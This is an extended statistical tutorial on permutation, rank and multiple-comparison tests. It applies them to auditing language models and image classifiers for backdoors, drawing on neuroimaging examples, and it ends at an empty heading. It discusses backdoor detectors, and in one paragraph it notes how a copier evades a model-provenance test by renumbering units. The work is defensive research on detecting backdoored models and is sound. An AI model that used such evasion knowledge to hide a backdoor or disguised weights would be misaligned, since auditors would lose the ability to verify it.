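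In the first, a lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. There are 70 possible orders, so if she cannot tell the difference, she has a 1 in 70 (1.4%) chance of identifying all four milk-first cups. This holds however she guesses, even if she has a favourite pattern of answers, because the order is random and she does not know it.

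In the second, Fisher imagines comparing the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. The men were not randomly assigned their nationalities, so the test is valid only if both groups are random samples from their populations. If the English sample came from the army and the French sample from schools, a small p-value would show that the groups differ, but it would be no evidence about the two nations. Hemerik and Goeman reserve "randomization test" for the first kind and "permutation test" for the second, though many statisticians use the terms interchangeably.

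An audit could use random assignment to justify exchangeability. For example, a developer could train 20 models in the same way, except that one, chosen at random, also gets a doubtful batch of data. If the data made no difference, that model would be exchangeable with the other 19 by design. But most audits start with a model that somebody downloaded or already distrusted, rather than one chosen at random. The auditor then has to assume that, if the model is clean, it came from the same process as her reference models. A difference in the training recipe can make that assumption false even if the model has no backdoor.

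The auditor is in a better position when she can generate the comparison data herself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a company that sells access to a well-known open model is running that model and not a cheaper or altered version. For each prompt, the auditor gets one response from the company and several from her own copy of the model. She scores each response by how predictable its words are under her copy, and records where the company's response ranks. If the company runs the same model with the same settings, all the responses to a prompt come from one distribution and are exchangeable. The auditor then tests whether the ranks are spread evenly over many prompts, as they should be in that case. But the test compares responses, which are easy to produce, and it can't show whether the original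 model was clean.

### Exchangeability blocks

The finger-tapping experiment in SnPM's manual has to assume that its 12 scans are exchangeable, because the experimenters alternated tapping and rest instead of randomising the order. The person's mental state may have drifted over the more than two hours of scanning. If it did, the scans are not exchangeable, and a labelling that calls the first six "tapping" would show a difference even if tapping had no effect.

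The manual's solution is to divide the 12 scans into three blocks of four consecutive scans, known as exchangeability blocks, and to reassign labels only within each block. Some drift remains, but much less occurs over four scans than over 12. Each block allows six labellings, so the total falls from 924 to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. Blocks of two would give more protection against drift but leave only 64 labellings.

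An auditor can use blocks in the same way. Suppose nine of her 19 references were trained with the suspect's learning rate and the other ten with a much higher one. If the learning rate affects the score, the suspect is exchangeable only with the nine. Their block contains ten models including the suspect, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, or 0.10.

A second suspect could make up for this. Suppose the same supplier also provided a model trained with the higher learning rate. The auditor can then relabel within both blocks, choosing one of the 10 models in the first and one of the 11 in the second, which gives 110 labellings. If her statistic is the sum of the two chosen models' scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/110, or about 0.009. The null hypothesis would be that both suspects are clean, so rejecting it would not tell her which one has the problem.

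Sometimes a permutation has to move a block of scores as a whole. Winkler and colleagues do this when each person in a study contributes several measurements that belong together. If the auditor runs each of her 19 references on ten sets of prompts, she has 190 reference scores but still only 19 references, because the ten scores from one model tend to resemble one another. She therefore has to swap all ten scores of one model with all ten of another. *Multi-level block permutation* describes this as changing the basic exchangeable unit from a single observation to a block. All the blocks have to be the same size, so she could not include a suspect that she ran on only one set of prompts.

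A researcher can also try to remove the unwanted influence instead of using blocks. Winkler and colleagues give the example of comparing men and women when age also affects the measurements. One standard method fits the effect of age, subtracts it, and permutes what remains. An auditor could do the same for the learning rate, as long as she included the suspect when fitting the learning rate's effect. The p-value is only approximate, because the fitting makes the remainders depend on one another.

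### A test with an exact null from symmetry

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from separate random weights or one derives from the other. The null distribution for this question requires no reference models and no assumption that models resemble each other. A developer might use the test to find out whether a competitor's model is a disguised fine-tune of its own.

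Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which combine the layer's inputs and pass on the result. Renumbering the units, while keeping each one's incoming and outgoing weights attached to it, reorders the entries in the weight matrices but doesn't change what the model does. Before training, the weights are random and every numbering is equally likely. The usual training algorithms update every unit by the same rule, so renumbering the units before training gives the same final model as renumbering them afterwards. The finished model was therefore just as likely to come out with any other numbering.

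This symmetry lets the tester build a comparison set from model A itself. The tester measures the distance between the weights of models A and B, then repeats the measurement with 99 copies of A whose units have been randomly renumbered. If A and B are independent, the real A is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, once ties are broken at random. If B is a fine-tune of A, the fifth unit in B still resembles the fifth unit in A, so the real A is much closer to B than the renumbered copies are, and the p-value is 0.01.

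Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from Llama 2. Earlier researchers had dismissed the raw distance between weights as unreliable because related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Ranking the distance against renumbered copies solved that problem. A faster version, which uses a formula instead of the copies, gave related pairs p-values too small for the computer to represent.

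The proof requires the symmetry only for A, so a developer can trust an alarm without knowing how anyone trained B. But a copier can escape detection by renumbering B's units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that still works after renumbering. They have no proof that it gives valid p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs its values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. They also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights. Comparing them at four points during training gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. They count this as no false positives, although the last value would have raised an alarm at the 0.05 level. One value that low in four tries would not be very surprising from a valid test.

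Renumbering doesn't help an auditor who is looking for a backdoor. A renumbered copy of the suspect behaves exactly like the original, so it has the same backdoor. Any score that doesn't depend on the numbering will be the same for the suspect and all 99 copies, and the p-value will be (1 + 99)/100 = 1. The auditor would need a transformation that turns the suspect into the model it would have been after clean training, and nobody knows of one. She has to train or find clean models instead, and defend the assumption that a clean suspect would be exchangeable with them.

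## One suspect and only a few reference models

An auditor who has to train or find her own clean models will seldom have many. With n references, the rank p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), the value it takes when the suspect outscores all of them. This minimum is 0.17 with 5 references, 0.05 with 19 and 0.001 with 999. An auditor who has 5 references and raises an alarm only at p ≤ 0.05 will never flag any model, so her false alarm rate and her power are both zero.

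Nineteen references are the fewest that allow a p-value of 0.05, and the suspect must outscore all of them to reach it. Suppose a backdoored model gets a score that only 2% of clean models exceed. With 19 references, the auditor catches it 68% of the time, because the chance that none of them exceeds its score is 0.98¹⁹. With 39, she can allow one reference to score higher, because (1 + 1)/40 is also 0.05, and she catches the model 82% of the time. With 99, she can allow four, and she catches it 95% of the time. The false alarm rate is 5% in all three cases, so extra references add power even if she never needs a smaller p-value.

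### More prompts are not more models

Running a prompt takes far less compute than training a model, so an auditor may hope to make up for having few reference models by using many prompts. Suppose she runs the suspect and five references on 1,000 prompts each. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, and the true averages of clean models have a standard deviation of 1. She pools the 5,000 reference scores and compares their average with the suspect's, using an ordinary test that treats all 6,000 scores as independent.

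The standard error in that test is 5 × √(1/1,000 + 1/5,000), or 0.17, so at the 5% level she raises an alarm when the suspect's average is more than about 0.28 above the references' average. But the gap between a clean suspect and the average of five references has a standard deviation of about 1.1, because clean models differ from one another. A clean suspect therefore sets off the alarm in 40% of audits. The rate is 23% with 100 prompts and 47% with 10,000. More prompts make the problem worse because the test can then detect even ordinary differences between models.

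Counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is called pseudoreplication. The null hypothesis is about how a model was produced, so the unit is the trained model. Using more prompts makes the measurement of each model more precise. In the example, going from 100 prompts to 10,000 lowers the standard deviation of the clean models' measured averages from 1.12 to 1.00, but no number of prompts will lower it below 1.

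Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, can cause the same problem. An auditor might save four late checkpoints from each of five clean training runs and count them as 20 references. If the four from each run score almost alike, a clean suspect from a separate run has about a one in six chance of outranking all 20, but the auditor would report p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

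### The false alarm rate with one particular reference set

The rank p-value controls the false alarm rate only on average over possible reference sets, and an auditor may use the same set for years. How far her own rate can stray from that average is easy to calculate if she raises an alarm when the suspect scores higher than every reference. Pick any fraction x, and find the score that a fraction x of clean models exceed. Her realised false alarm rate is above x only if all n references fall below that score. Each does so with probability 1 − x, so if the references are independent, the probability that her rate exceeds x is

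(1 − x)ⁿ.

With 19 references, the rate exceeds the advertised 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. It exceeds 10% with probability 14%.

| References | Average false alarm rate | Median rate | Rate that one reference set in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 13% | 45% |
| 19 | 5% | 3.6% | 15% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.3% |

The unlucky rate is about three times the average in every row, because the alarm threshold rises as the reference set grows. If the auditor instead keeps the threshold at p ≤ 0.05, extra references make the false alarm rate more predictable. One reference set in 20 gives a rate above 9% with 99 references, and above about 6% with 999.

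Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) give the general result in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. If the auditor raises an alarm at p ≤ α, the realised rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number. This reduces to the formula above when ℓ is 1. They point out that a company with one expensive reference set can learn very little from the average guarantee about how its own detector will perform.

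They therefore propose a stronger guarantee, calibration-conditional validity. The user picks a confidence level, such as 90%, and raises the p-values so that at least 90% of reference sets keep the false alarm rate within the limit at all thresholds at once. With 1,000 references, one version of this adjustment raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. With 19 references, the same formula gives a smallest p-value of about 0.2, so the auditor in the running example could never raise an alarm at 0.05. She would need about 90 references to do so.

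If she cares about only one rule, she needs fewer references. To be 95% confident that "higher than every reference" has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, she needs 59 references, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. These calculations require the references to be independent, whereas the rank p-value needs only exchangeability. Separately trained fine-tunes of one base model can meet the independence requirement, but the guarantee then covers only suspects built on that base.

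Whether the average is good enough depends on how the auditor uses the references. For a single audit with a freshly drawn reference set, 5% fairly describes the risk. But if a company screens every model it downloads against the same 19 fine-tunes, one unlucky draw affects all the verdicts. Reusing the references also makes the p-values of different suspects depend on one another. This is a problem if someone combines them with Fisher's method to test whether a whole batch is clean, because that method assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times the size of a large reference set, a nominal 5% test of this kind gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

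### Three standard deviations above five references

The rank p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so an auditor who wants to take into account how far the suspect is above the references has to assume a shape for the distribution of clean scores. Auditors usually assume a normal distribution and report how many standard deviations the suspect is above the clean average. Under that assumption, if the auditor knew the true average and standard deviation, a clean model would score more than three standard deviations above the average only 0.13% of the time.

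With five references she knows neither. Crawford and Howell proposed a test for this situation in 1998, for neuropsychologists comparing one patient with a small control group. If x is the patient's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n controls, they calculate

t = (x − m) / (s √(1 + 1/n))

and compare it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root represents the variation of a single healthy person, and the 1/n represents the error in the controls' mean. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, which allows for the error in s.

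For a suspect three standard deviations above the mean of five references, t is 3/√1.2, or 2.74, with four degrees of freedom, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.026. An auditor who flags models at "three sigma" has a false alarm rate of about 2.6%, some 19 times the 0.13% she expects. To achieve 0.13%, she would have to require more than seven standard deviations. With 19 references, the false alarm rate at three standard deviations is 0.45%.

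A common mistake is to use the ordinary one-sample t-test, which divides by s/√n. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* notes that this test treats the patient's score, here the suspect's, as a constant. At a nominal 5% level, it would flag 22% of clean suspects with five references and 35% with 19. The rate rises with the number of references, as it did with the number of prompts, because the auditor is testing whether the suspect differs from the average clean model, and nearly every clean model does.

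Crawford and Howell's test can produce much smaller p-values than ranking can. Suppose that, on the feature where the suspect scored 7, the 19 references average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The test gives p = 0.002, compared with 0.05 from the ranks, because it assumes that clean models' scores are normally distributed. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation puts 0.04% of clean models above 7. An exponential curve with the same mean and standard deviation, starting at 1.8, puts 1.3% there, about 30 times as many. All 19 references scored below 7, so the auditor has no data above 7, where the choice of curve matters most.

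### Healthy brains that looked abnormal

Neuroimaging researchers have measured how badly the assumption of normality can fail. In *When the single matters more than the group*, Scarpazza, Sartori and colleagues (2013) studied a method that estimates the amount of grey matter at each voxel of a brain scan. Other researchers had been using it to compare single patients with control groups, some with ten controls or fewer. Scarpazza and colleagues compared each of 200 people who had no neurological or psychiatric diagnosis with 16 healthy controls of the same sex and about the same age. They used a two-sample t-test at each voxel. When one sample is a single person, this test has the same formula as Crawford and Howell's, apart from an adjustment for age.

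The software corrected the results for searching the whole brain, so about 5% of these healthy people should have shown a significant increase in grey matter somewhere. Instead, 93.5% did, and 71% showed a significant decrease. The average person had more than seven separate regions of apparent increase. At a stricter corrected threshold of 0.001, about 0.1% should have shown an increase, but 49% still did.

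Scarpazza and colleagues blame natural variation between brains, as well as scores that do not follow a normal distribution. Non-normality does less damage when a researcher compares two groups of equal size, partly because averages of many people are closer to normal than individual scores are. There is no averaging with one person, and an audit of one suspect model has the same weakness.

They tested the explanation in a follow-up, *When the Single Matters more than the Group (II)* (Scarpazza, Nichols and colleagues, 2016). This time they compared one healthy person at a time with 100 controls and ran both the t-test and a permutation test on the same control groups. The t-test produced false increases in 48% of comparisons in a Beijing sample and 51% in one from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and false decreases in 31% and 27%. The permutation test's error rates, averaged over three levels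 of image smoothing, were between 3.6% and 6.3%. The control groups overlapped because the researchers drew them from only 198 people in each city, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

With the 16 controls in the first study, the smallest p-value a permutation test could have produced is 1/17, or 0.059, so it could not have found anything at the 0.05 level. The t-test appeared to overcome that limit, but most of its findings in healthy people were false. *Voxel‐based magnetic resonance image postprocessing in epilepsy* (2017), by a different team, also reports false positives, in 10% to 68% of healthy controls at a corrected level of 0.05, depending on which of four kinds of brain map the researchers used.

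### Backdoor detectors that use no reference models

Some backdoor detectors get around the shortage of clean models by comparing parts of the suspect model with one another. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is an early example for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the classifier assign that label to almost any image. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that label should need an unusually small patch.

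To decide which patches are unusually small, the method uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). It finds the median patch size, measures how far each label's patch size is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. If the median patch size is 60 and the MAD is 10, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label that needs a patch of 20 has an anomaly index of (60 − 20)/14.8, or 2.7. The method flags any label whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

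Unlike an ordinary z-score, this index uses the median and the MAD, which one or two extreme labels barely affect. But the cutoff of 2 is still based on a normal distribution, in which 2.3% of ordinary labels fall beyond it on the small side. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that patch sizes cannot be negative and that their distribution is lopsided. They cite later work in which the MAD also performed well on asymmetric data. The MAD may therefore be a good measure of spread here, but that does not show that 2.3% is the right tail probability. For a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, a normal distribution predicts about 29 false flags. Wang, Yao and colleagues found 23 in the backdoored version and none in the clean version.

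All six backdoored models in the main experiment had an index above 3, and all the clean versions had an index below 2. Two of the backdoored models came from the same original, so there were only five different clean models. By the formula, a detector with a false alarm rate of 45% would still have a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms on those five.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look for an unusually large score instead. For each class, their method searches for the input on which the classifier prefers that class by the widest margin. It sets aside the largest of these margins, fits a Gamma distribution to the rest, and calculates

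p = 1 − H(r)ᴷ⁻¹,

where r is the largest margin, H(r) is the fitted probability that one class falls below it, and K is the number of classes. The exponent allows for the fact that r is the largest of many values. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.05, r must be so large that a single class would exceed it with probability below 0.6%. This controls the false alarm rate only if the Gamma distribution describes the upper tail and a clean model's classes are comparable with one another. Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that severely unequal numbers of training examples per class may cause false detections.

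A more recent detector, described by Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) in *No Trust Issues Here*, leaves out the exponent. They built it on MM-BD for the Rayan AI Contest, run by Sharif University of Technology. The detector scores each class by how confident it can make the classifier in that class by altering the classifier's activations. It then fits an exponential distribution to all the scores except the highest, and calls the model backdoored if the highest score has a tail probability below 0.08. It classified about 78% of the test models correctly, one percentage point behind the winner. They put the original MM-BD at about 60%.

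The cutoff of 0.08 does not mean a false alarm rate of 8%. Suppose a clean classifier has ten classes whose scores are independent draws from one exponential distribution. The chance that at least one score falls in the top 8% is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Fitting the curve only to the nine lower scores makes its tail too short, which pushes the false alarm rate above 80%. If half the contest models were clean, a detector with that rate could not have been right more than about 60% of the time. The clean models' scores were therefore probably much less spread out than the exponential assumption implies. Nafisi and colleagues tried every candidate distribution in a standard software library and kept the exponential because it best separated clean from backdoored models, not because it best described clean ones. That is sensible for a contest, but it makes 0.08 a tuned setting. The detector's accuracy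 doesn't reveal its false alarm rate either, because with half the models clean, 78% accuracy is compatible with any rate from 0 to 44%.

An auditor with some clean classifiers can use these scores without relying on the assumed curves. Wang, Xiang and colleagues mention using clean classifiers, if available, to set the threshold. The auditor would run the whole detector, including the curve fitting, on each reference and rank the suspect's result among theirs. A badly chosen curve could then reduce the test's power but not raise its false alarm rate. With n references, the p-value still can't go below 1/(n + 1), however many classes each model has.

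## Searching thousands of sites at once

The rank p-value of 0.05 for the feature that scored 7 is valid only if the auditor picked that feature before she saw any scores. She scored 32,000 features in every model and noticed this one because it stood out. With that many features, at least one will stand out in almost any model. Neuroimaging researchers have the same problem when they test every voxel in a brain scan. In the best-known demonstration, tests that weren't corrected for multiple comparisons found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

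### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, alternating with periods of rest, and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner recorded 140 images in about five and a half minutes, and the researchers tested each voxel for a difference between the photograph and rest periods.

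A voxel counted as active if its t statistic was above 3.15 (p < 0.001) and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 were active, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. At a threshold of 0.001, 8,064 tests give about eight false positives on average. The researchers also smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels pass or fail together, so chance could plausibly produce 16. When they corrected for the number of tests, using either of two methods, no active voxels remained, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

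Bennett had expected some false positives, but their location "really floored" him, he wrote in a blog post quoted in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*. Three significant voxels sat together along the midline of the salmon's brain. An interpretability audit can produce the same kind of coincidence, because if chance picks out a few hundred features, some may well have labels such as "deception".

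Researchers knew how to correct for this long before the salmon study, but many did not do so. A later journal article with the same title includes a survey of 490 brain-imaging studies published in five journals in 2008, of which 347 used a correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 studies did.

### Two error rates

With 19 references, the suspect gets p = 0.05 on any feature where it scores higher than all of them. Ignoring ties, exactly one of the 20 models scores highest on each of the 32,000 features, so each model scores highest on 1,600 features on average. A clean suspect has the same expected count, so if the auditor flagged every feature with p ≤ 0.05, she would report about 1,600 features in a clean model. Correlation between features does not change this average, but it makes the count vary more from model to model.

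Let V be the number of false alarms and R the total number of alarms. The familywise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. For k independent tests at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten tests and practically 100% for 32,000. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, counting V/R as 0 when there are no alarms. An auditor who keeps this rate at 5% and usually flags about 100 features should expect around five of them to be false alarms.

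If the suspect model is entirely clean, every alarm is false, so the fraction of alarms that are false (V/R) is 1 whenever there is an alarm, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some features really are unusual, the two rates can differ, and controlling the false discovery rate permits more false alarms as the number of true ones grows.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

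To apply the Bonferroni correction, the auditor divides the significance level α by the number of tests m and flags a feature only if its p-value is at most α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The familywise error rate is therefore at most m × α/m = α, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. The auditor chooses a limit q and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. She finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than iq/m, and flags the features with the i smallest p-values. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, illustrate the procedure with 17 p-values and a generous q of 0.20. These are the eight smallest:

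| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.20/17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.082 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.094 |

The other nine are above their limits too, so the procedure flags six tests. With the same 20%, the Bonferroni limit for every test is 0.20/17, or 0.012, and only two p-values meet it.

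The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, which Winkler, Taylor and colleagues consider typical of brain images. A stricter version, which works under any dependence, divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This sum is 3.4 for 17 tests and about 11 for 32,000. In the example, the stricter version flags only one test.

With few references, neither method helps the auditor. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.05/32,000, or 1/640,000, and she would need 639,999 clean fine-tunes to get a rank p-value that small. With 19 references, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, which meets the Benjamini–Hochberg limit at q = 0.05 only at rank 32,000, so the suspect would have to outscore all 19 references on every feature. Even with 999 references and q = 0.10, the procedure would flag either nothing or at least 320 features.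 The suspect could reach 320 by coming first on that many features, but a clean model comes first on only about 32. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues write that this loss of power remains an unsolved problem when researchers have very few permutations and cannot get more.

### The maximum statistic

The auditor can avoid the problem by reducing each model to one number before she ranks anything.

1. She scores all 32,000 features in all 20 models in the same way.
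2. For each model, she records the largest score, whichever feature it comes from.
3. She ranks the suspect's largest score among those of the references and calculates the rank p-value as before.

Suppose the suspect's largest score is the 7, and the references' largest scores run from 4.4 to 6. The suspect ranks first, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. The feature had the same p-value before, but this one accounts for the search. If one reference had scored 7.2 on an unrelated feature, p would be 0.10.

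The method controls the familywise error rate because a false positive occurs somewhere "if and only if the maximum over the set exceeds the decision threshold", as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* puts it for brain scans. An auditor who limits how often a clean model's maximum raises an alarm therefore limits how often any of its features does. The earlier proof for the rank p-value then applies to the maxima, under the somewhat stronger assumption that the models' whole sets of 32,000 scores are exchangeable, not just their scores on one feature.

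Correlation between features is not a problem. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) notes that the usual formula for the distribution of a maximum assumes independent tests, but that permutations give the distribution without this assumption. The auditor never mixes scores from different models, so features that are correlated in the suspect are also correlated in the references, and the references' maxima already reflect this correlation.

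If the scores of the 32,000 features were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, 5% of clean models would have a maximum score above 4.7. If the features were really 100 groups of identical copies, that cutoff would be 3.3. The reference models' maxima would be lower in the second case, so the auditor could use a lower threshold without knowing that the groups existed. With Bonferroni, she would still require 4.7.

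The maximum statistic can reach p = 0.05 with 19 reference models, whereas Bonferroni on separate rank p-values needs about 640,000. It needs fewer because it compares scores across features, so a 7 on one feature ranks above a 6 on another. The false alarm rate is correct even if those two scores mean quite different things, but the power may be poor.

### When a few noisy features supply every maximum

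On the feature where the suspect scored 7, the references averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose that on another feature all 19 references score between −0.1 and 0.1, and the suspect scores 2. The second result is much more unusual, but it doesn't change the suspect's maximum, which is still 7. If clean models vary widely on a few features, nearly all the maxima will come from those features, and a defect anywhere else will usually go unnoticed.

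The usual remedy is to standardise each feature, so that every score is a number of standard deviations from that feature's average. The auditor has to do this symmetrically, for example by leaving each model out of its own average. She also has to estimate 32,000 averages and standard deviations from a handful of models. Some of the estimated standard deviations will be much too small by chance, inflating the scores on those features. If she knew the true values, and the features were independent and normally distributed, 5% of clean models would have a standardised maximum above 4.7. When she estimates the values from 19 models, that threshold rises to 6.8.

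Under the same assumptions, the feature that scored 7 is unremarkable once scores are standardised. It is 3.3 standard deviations above the references' average, and a clean model would have about 70 of its 32,000 features at least that far out. The clean model's largest standardised score would usually be above 5, so the suspect's p-value would depend on its other features. Raw scores are better for finding large changes, while standardised scores help find changes that are unusual for a particular feature. The auditor has to choose between them before seeing the results.

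If she converted each score to a rank p-value and took the smallest one in each model, all features would be on the same scale, but the overall p-value would be 1. Every model ranks first on about 1,600 features, so the smallest p-value would be 1/20 in all 20 models. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, describe a milder form of this problem in brain images, where ties among coarse p-values make the correction less powerful. They instead convert each statistic with a standard formula that treats it as following a known distribution. The converted values need not be valid p-values, because the final p-value comes from the permutations.

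### From an unusual model to an unusual feature

A small p-value for the maximum is evidence that something in the suspect is unusual, but the auditor needs a stronger guarantee to identify which feature is unusual.

A procedure has weak control of the familywise error rate if its guarantee holds only when every feature is ordinary. Ranking the models by their average score over all 32,000 features is an example. An alarm from this ranking may be justified, but it doesn't identify any particular feature. Strong control means that the probability of flagging even one ordinary feature stays below the limit, no matter which other features are unusual.

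The maximum statistic can provide strong control if the auditor compares each of the suspect's features with the references' maxima. If a backdoor has altered 50 features and left the rest alone, she wrongly flags an unaltered feature only when it outscores every reference's maximum over all features, and therefore also every reference's maximum over the unaltered ones. With 19 references, this happens at most 5% of the time, provided that the unaltered features have the same joint distribution as they would in a clean model, a condition called subset pivotality. A change in an early layer can alter many features in later layers. She would be right to flag those features because they are unusual too, but she might mistake a side effect for the backdoor itself.

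Westfall and Young devised a step-down version that can flag more features. Suppose the highest maximum among the references is 6, on the same feature where the suspect scored 7. The suspect's second-highest score is 5.8, on a different feature, and no other reference has a maximum that high. Compared with the original maxima, this second feature gets p = 2/20 = 0.10. The auditor has already flagged the first feature, so she removes it from all 20 models and takes the maxima again. The reference that had 6 now has 5.1, and the second feature gets p = 0.05. She continues down the list until a feature fails the test. Removing only a few features out of 32,000 will usually change the maxima very little.

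The justification is a general principle called closed testing. A researcher may declare one feature unusual if a valid test rejects every group of features that contains it, including the group with only that feature. With four features, eight groups contain any given feature. With 32,000, there are far too many groups to test, but Brainder explains that the maximum provides a shortcut, because the largest score in the whole set is also the largest in every subset that includes it.

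Brain-imaging researchers often test groups of neighbouring voxels rather than single ones. They pick a cut-off, join adjacent voxels above it into clusters, and flag any cluster of a size that even the largest would rarely reach under the null hypothesis. *Cluster extent inference revisited* (Goeman, Górecki and colleagues, 2022) explains that a significant cluster is evidence only that at least one voxel inside it is active. It reports six significant clusters, of between 100 and 8,870 voxels, in a memory experiment with 80 people. The smallest gave the most precise location, because it narrowed the ‌search for an active voxel to 100 candidates.

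They therefore calculate a lower bound on the share of truly active voxels in each cluster. This bound was 37% for the largest cluster and 10% for the smallest. Such bounds hold for all possible regions at once, so a researcher can choose a region after seeing the results.

In *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis* (2020), Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues use permutations to get similar bounds. They use the permuted data to set a series of p-value limits so that, with 95% confidence, fewer than u inactive voxels have p-values at or below the u-th limit, for every u at once. In one example, 328 of the 1,000 voxels in a chosen region had p-values at or below the 97th limit. At most 96 of those could be inactive, so at least 232 were active.

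An auditor could group features by layer or by label, even though they don't have neighbours the way voxels do. She could select every feature whose label mentions secrecy, even after seeing the scores, and calculate a lower bound on how many are truly unusual. The 20 possible labellings in the running example are just enough to give this bound 95% confidence, but with so few references it might often be zero.

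### Which tests belong to the same search

An audit rarely applies just one tool to one layer. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* defines a family as a group of tests "which are somehow related to each other", which leaves a lot to judgement. A workable rule for audits is to group tests by the decision an alarm would lead to. If the company would reject the model because of an anomaly in any layer, with any tool or on any set of prompts, all of those tests belong to one family.

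Winkler, Webster and colleagues list several ways in which brain-imaging researchers run multiple tests without correcting for them, such as using several kinds of scan or processing the same scan in several ways. They propose taking the maximum over all of these as well as over all voxels. An auditor with three tools can do the same. If she used each tool separately at the 5% level, her false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, and a Bonferroni correction would require 59 references. If she converts the results to a common scale and takes each model's maximum over all three tools, 19 references are enough.

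A larger family of scores reduces power somewhat. Scoring the features in four layers on ten sets of prompts would give her 40 times as many scores per model. For independent normal scores with known averages and standard deviations, the 5% limit on the maximum would rise only from 4.7 to 5.4. The greater danger is that the extra layers or prompts include some very noisy scores.

Screening many models is harder because taking the maximum over features corrects only for the search within each model. A company that screens 200 clean models at the 5% level should expect ten false alarms. A Bonferroni correction over the models would require p ≤ 0.05/200, which needs at least 3,999 references. The company could instead control the false discovery rate among the flagged models. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid when all the suspect models share one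 reference set. But with 99 references, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. At q = 0.10, the procedure compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.10k/200, which reaches 0.01 only at k = 20, so it would flag either no models or at least 20. With 999 references, it could flag as few as two.

### When the false discovery rate is the better target

Strict control of the familywise error rate can hide most real effects. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, simulated an image of 100 × 100 pixels with a real signal in a central square of 50 × 50. Testing at the 5% level without correction, they detected 80% of the signal pixels, along with many false positives. Bonferroni correction removed all the false positives but detected only 16% of the signal pixels. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure detected 54% of the signal pixels, and 4.9%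 of the pixels it flagged were false positives.

The false discovery rate suits that image well because the signal filled a quarter of it. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* recommends it to researchers who will accept more false positives to get more true ones, and recommends familywise control when the null hypothesis is true everywhere. An auditor deciding whether to accuse a supplier should control the familywise error rate, since one false alarm could lead to a false accusation. If she already has good reason to think the model is defective and wants a list of features to investigate, the false discovery rate is a better choice. Checking a few false entries will take her some time, but a feature she misses may be the one that explains the behaviour.

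An auditor can't assume that the false discovery rate for a whole list applies to part of it. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly when researchers test for effects in both directions and then interpret the positive and negative ones separately. If nearly all the real effects are positive, almost all of the few negative findings can be false, even though the rate over the whole list is 5%. Similarly, an auditor might flag 100 features, of which about five are false, and report only the four whose labels sound sinister, all of which could be false.

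### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

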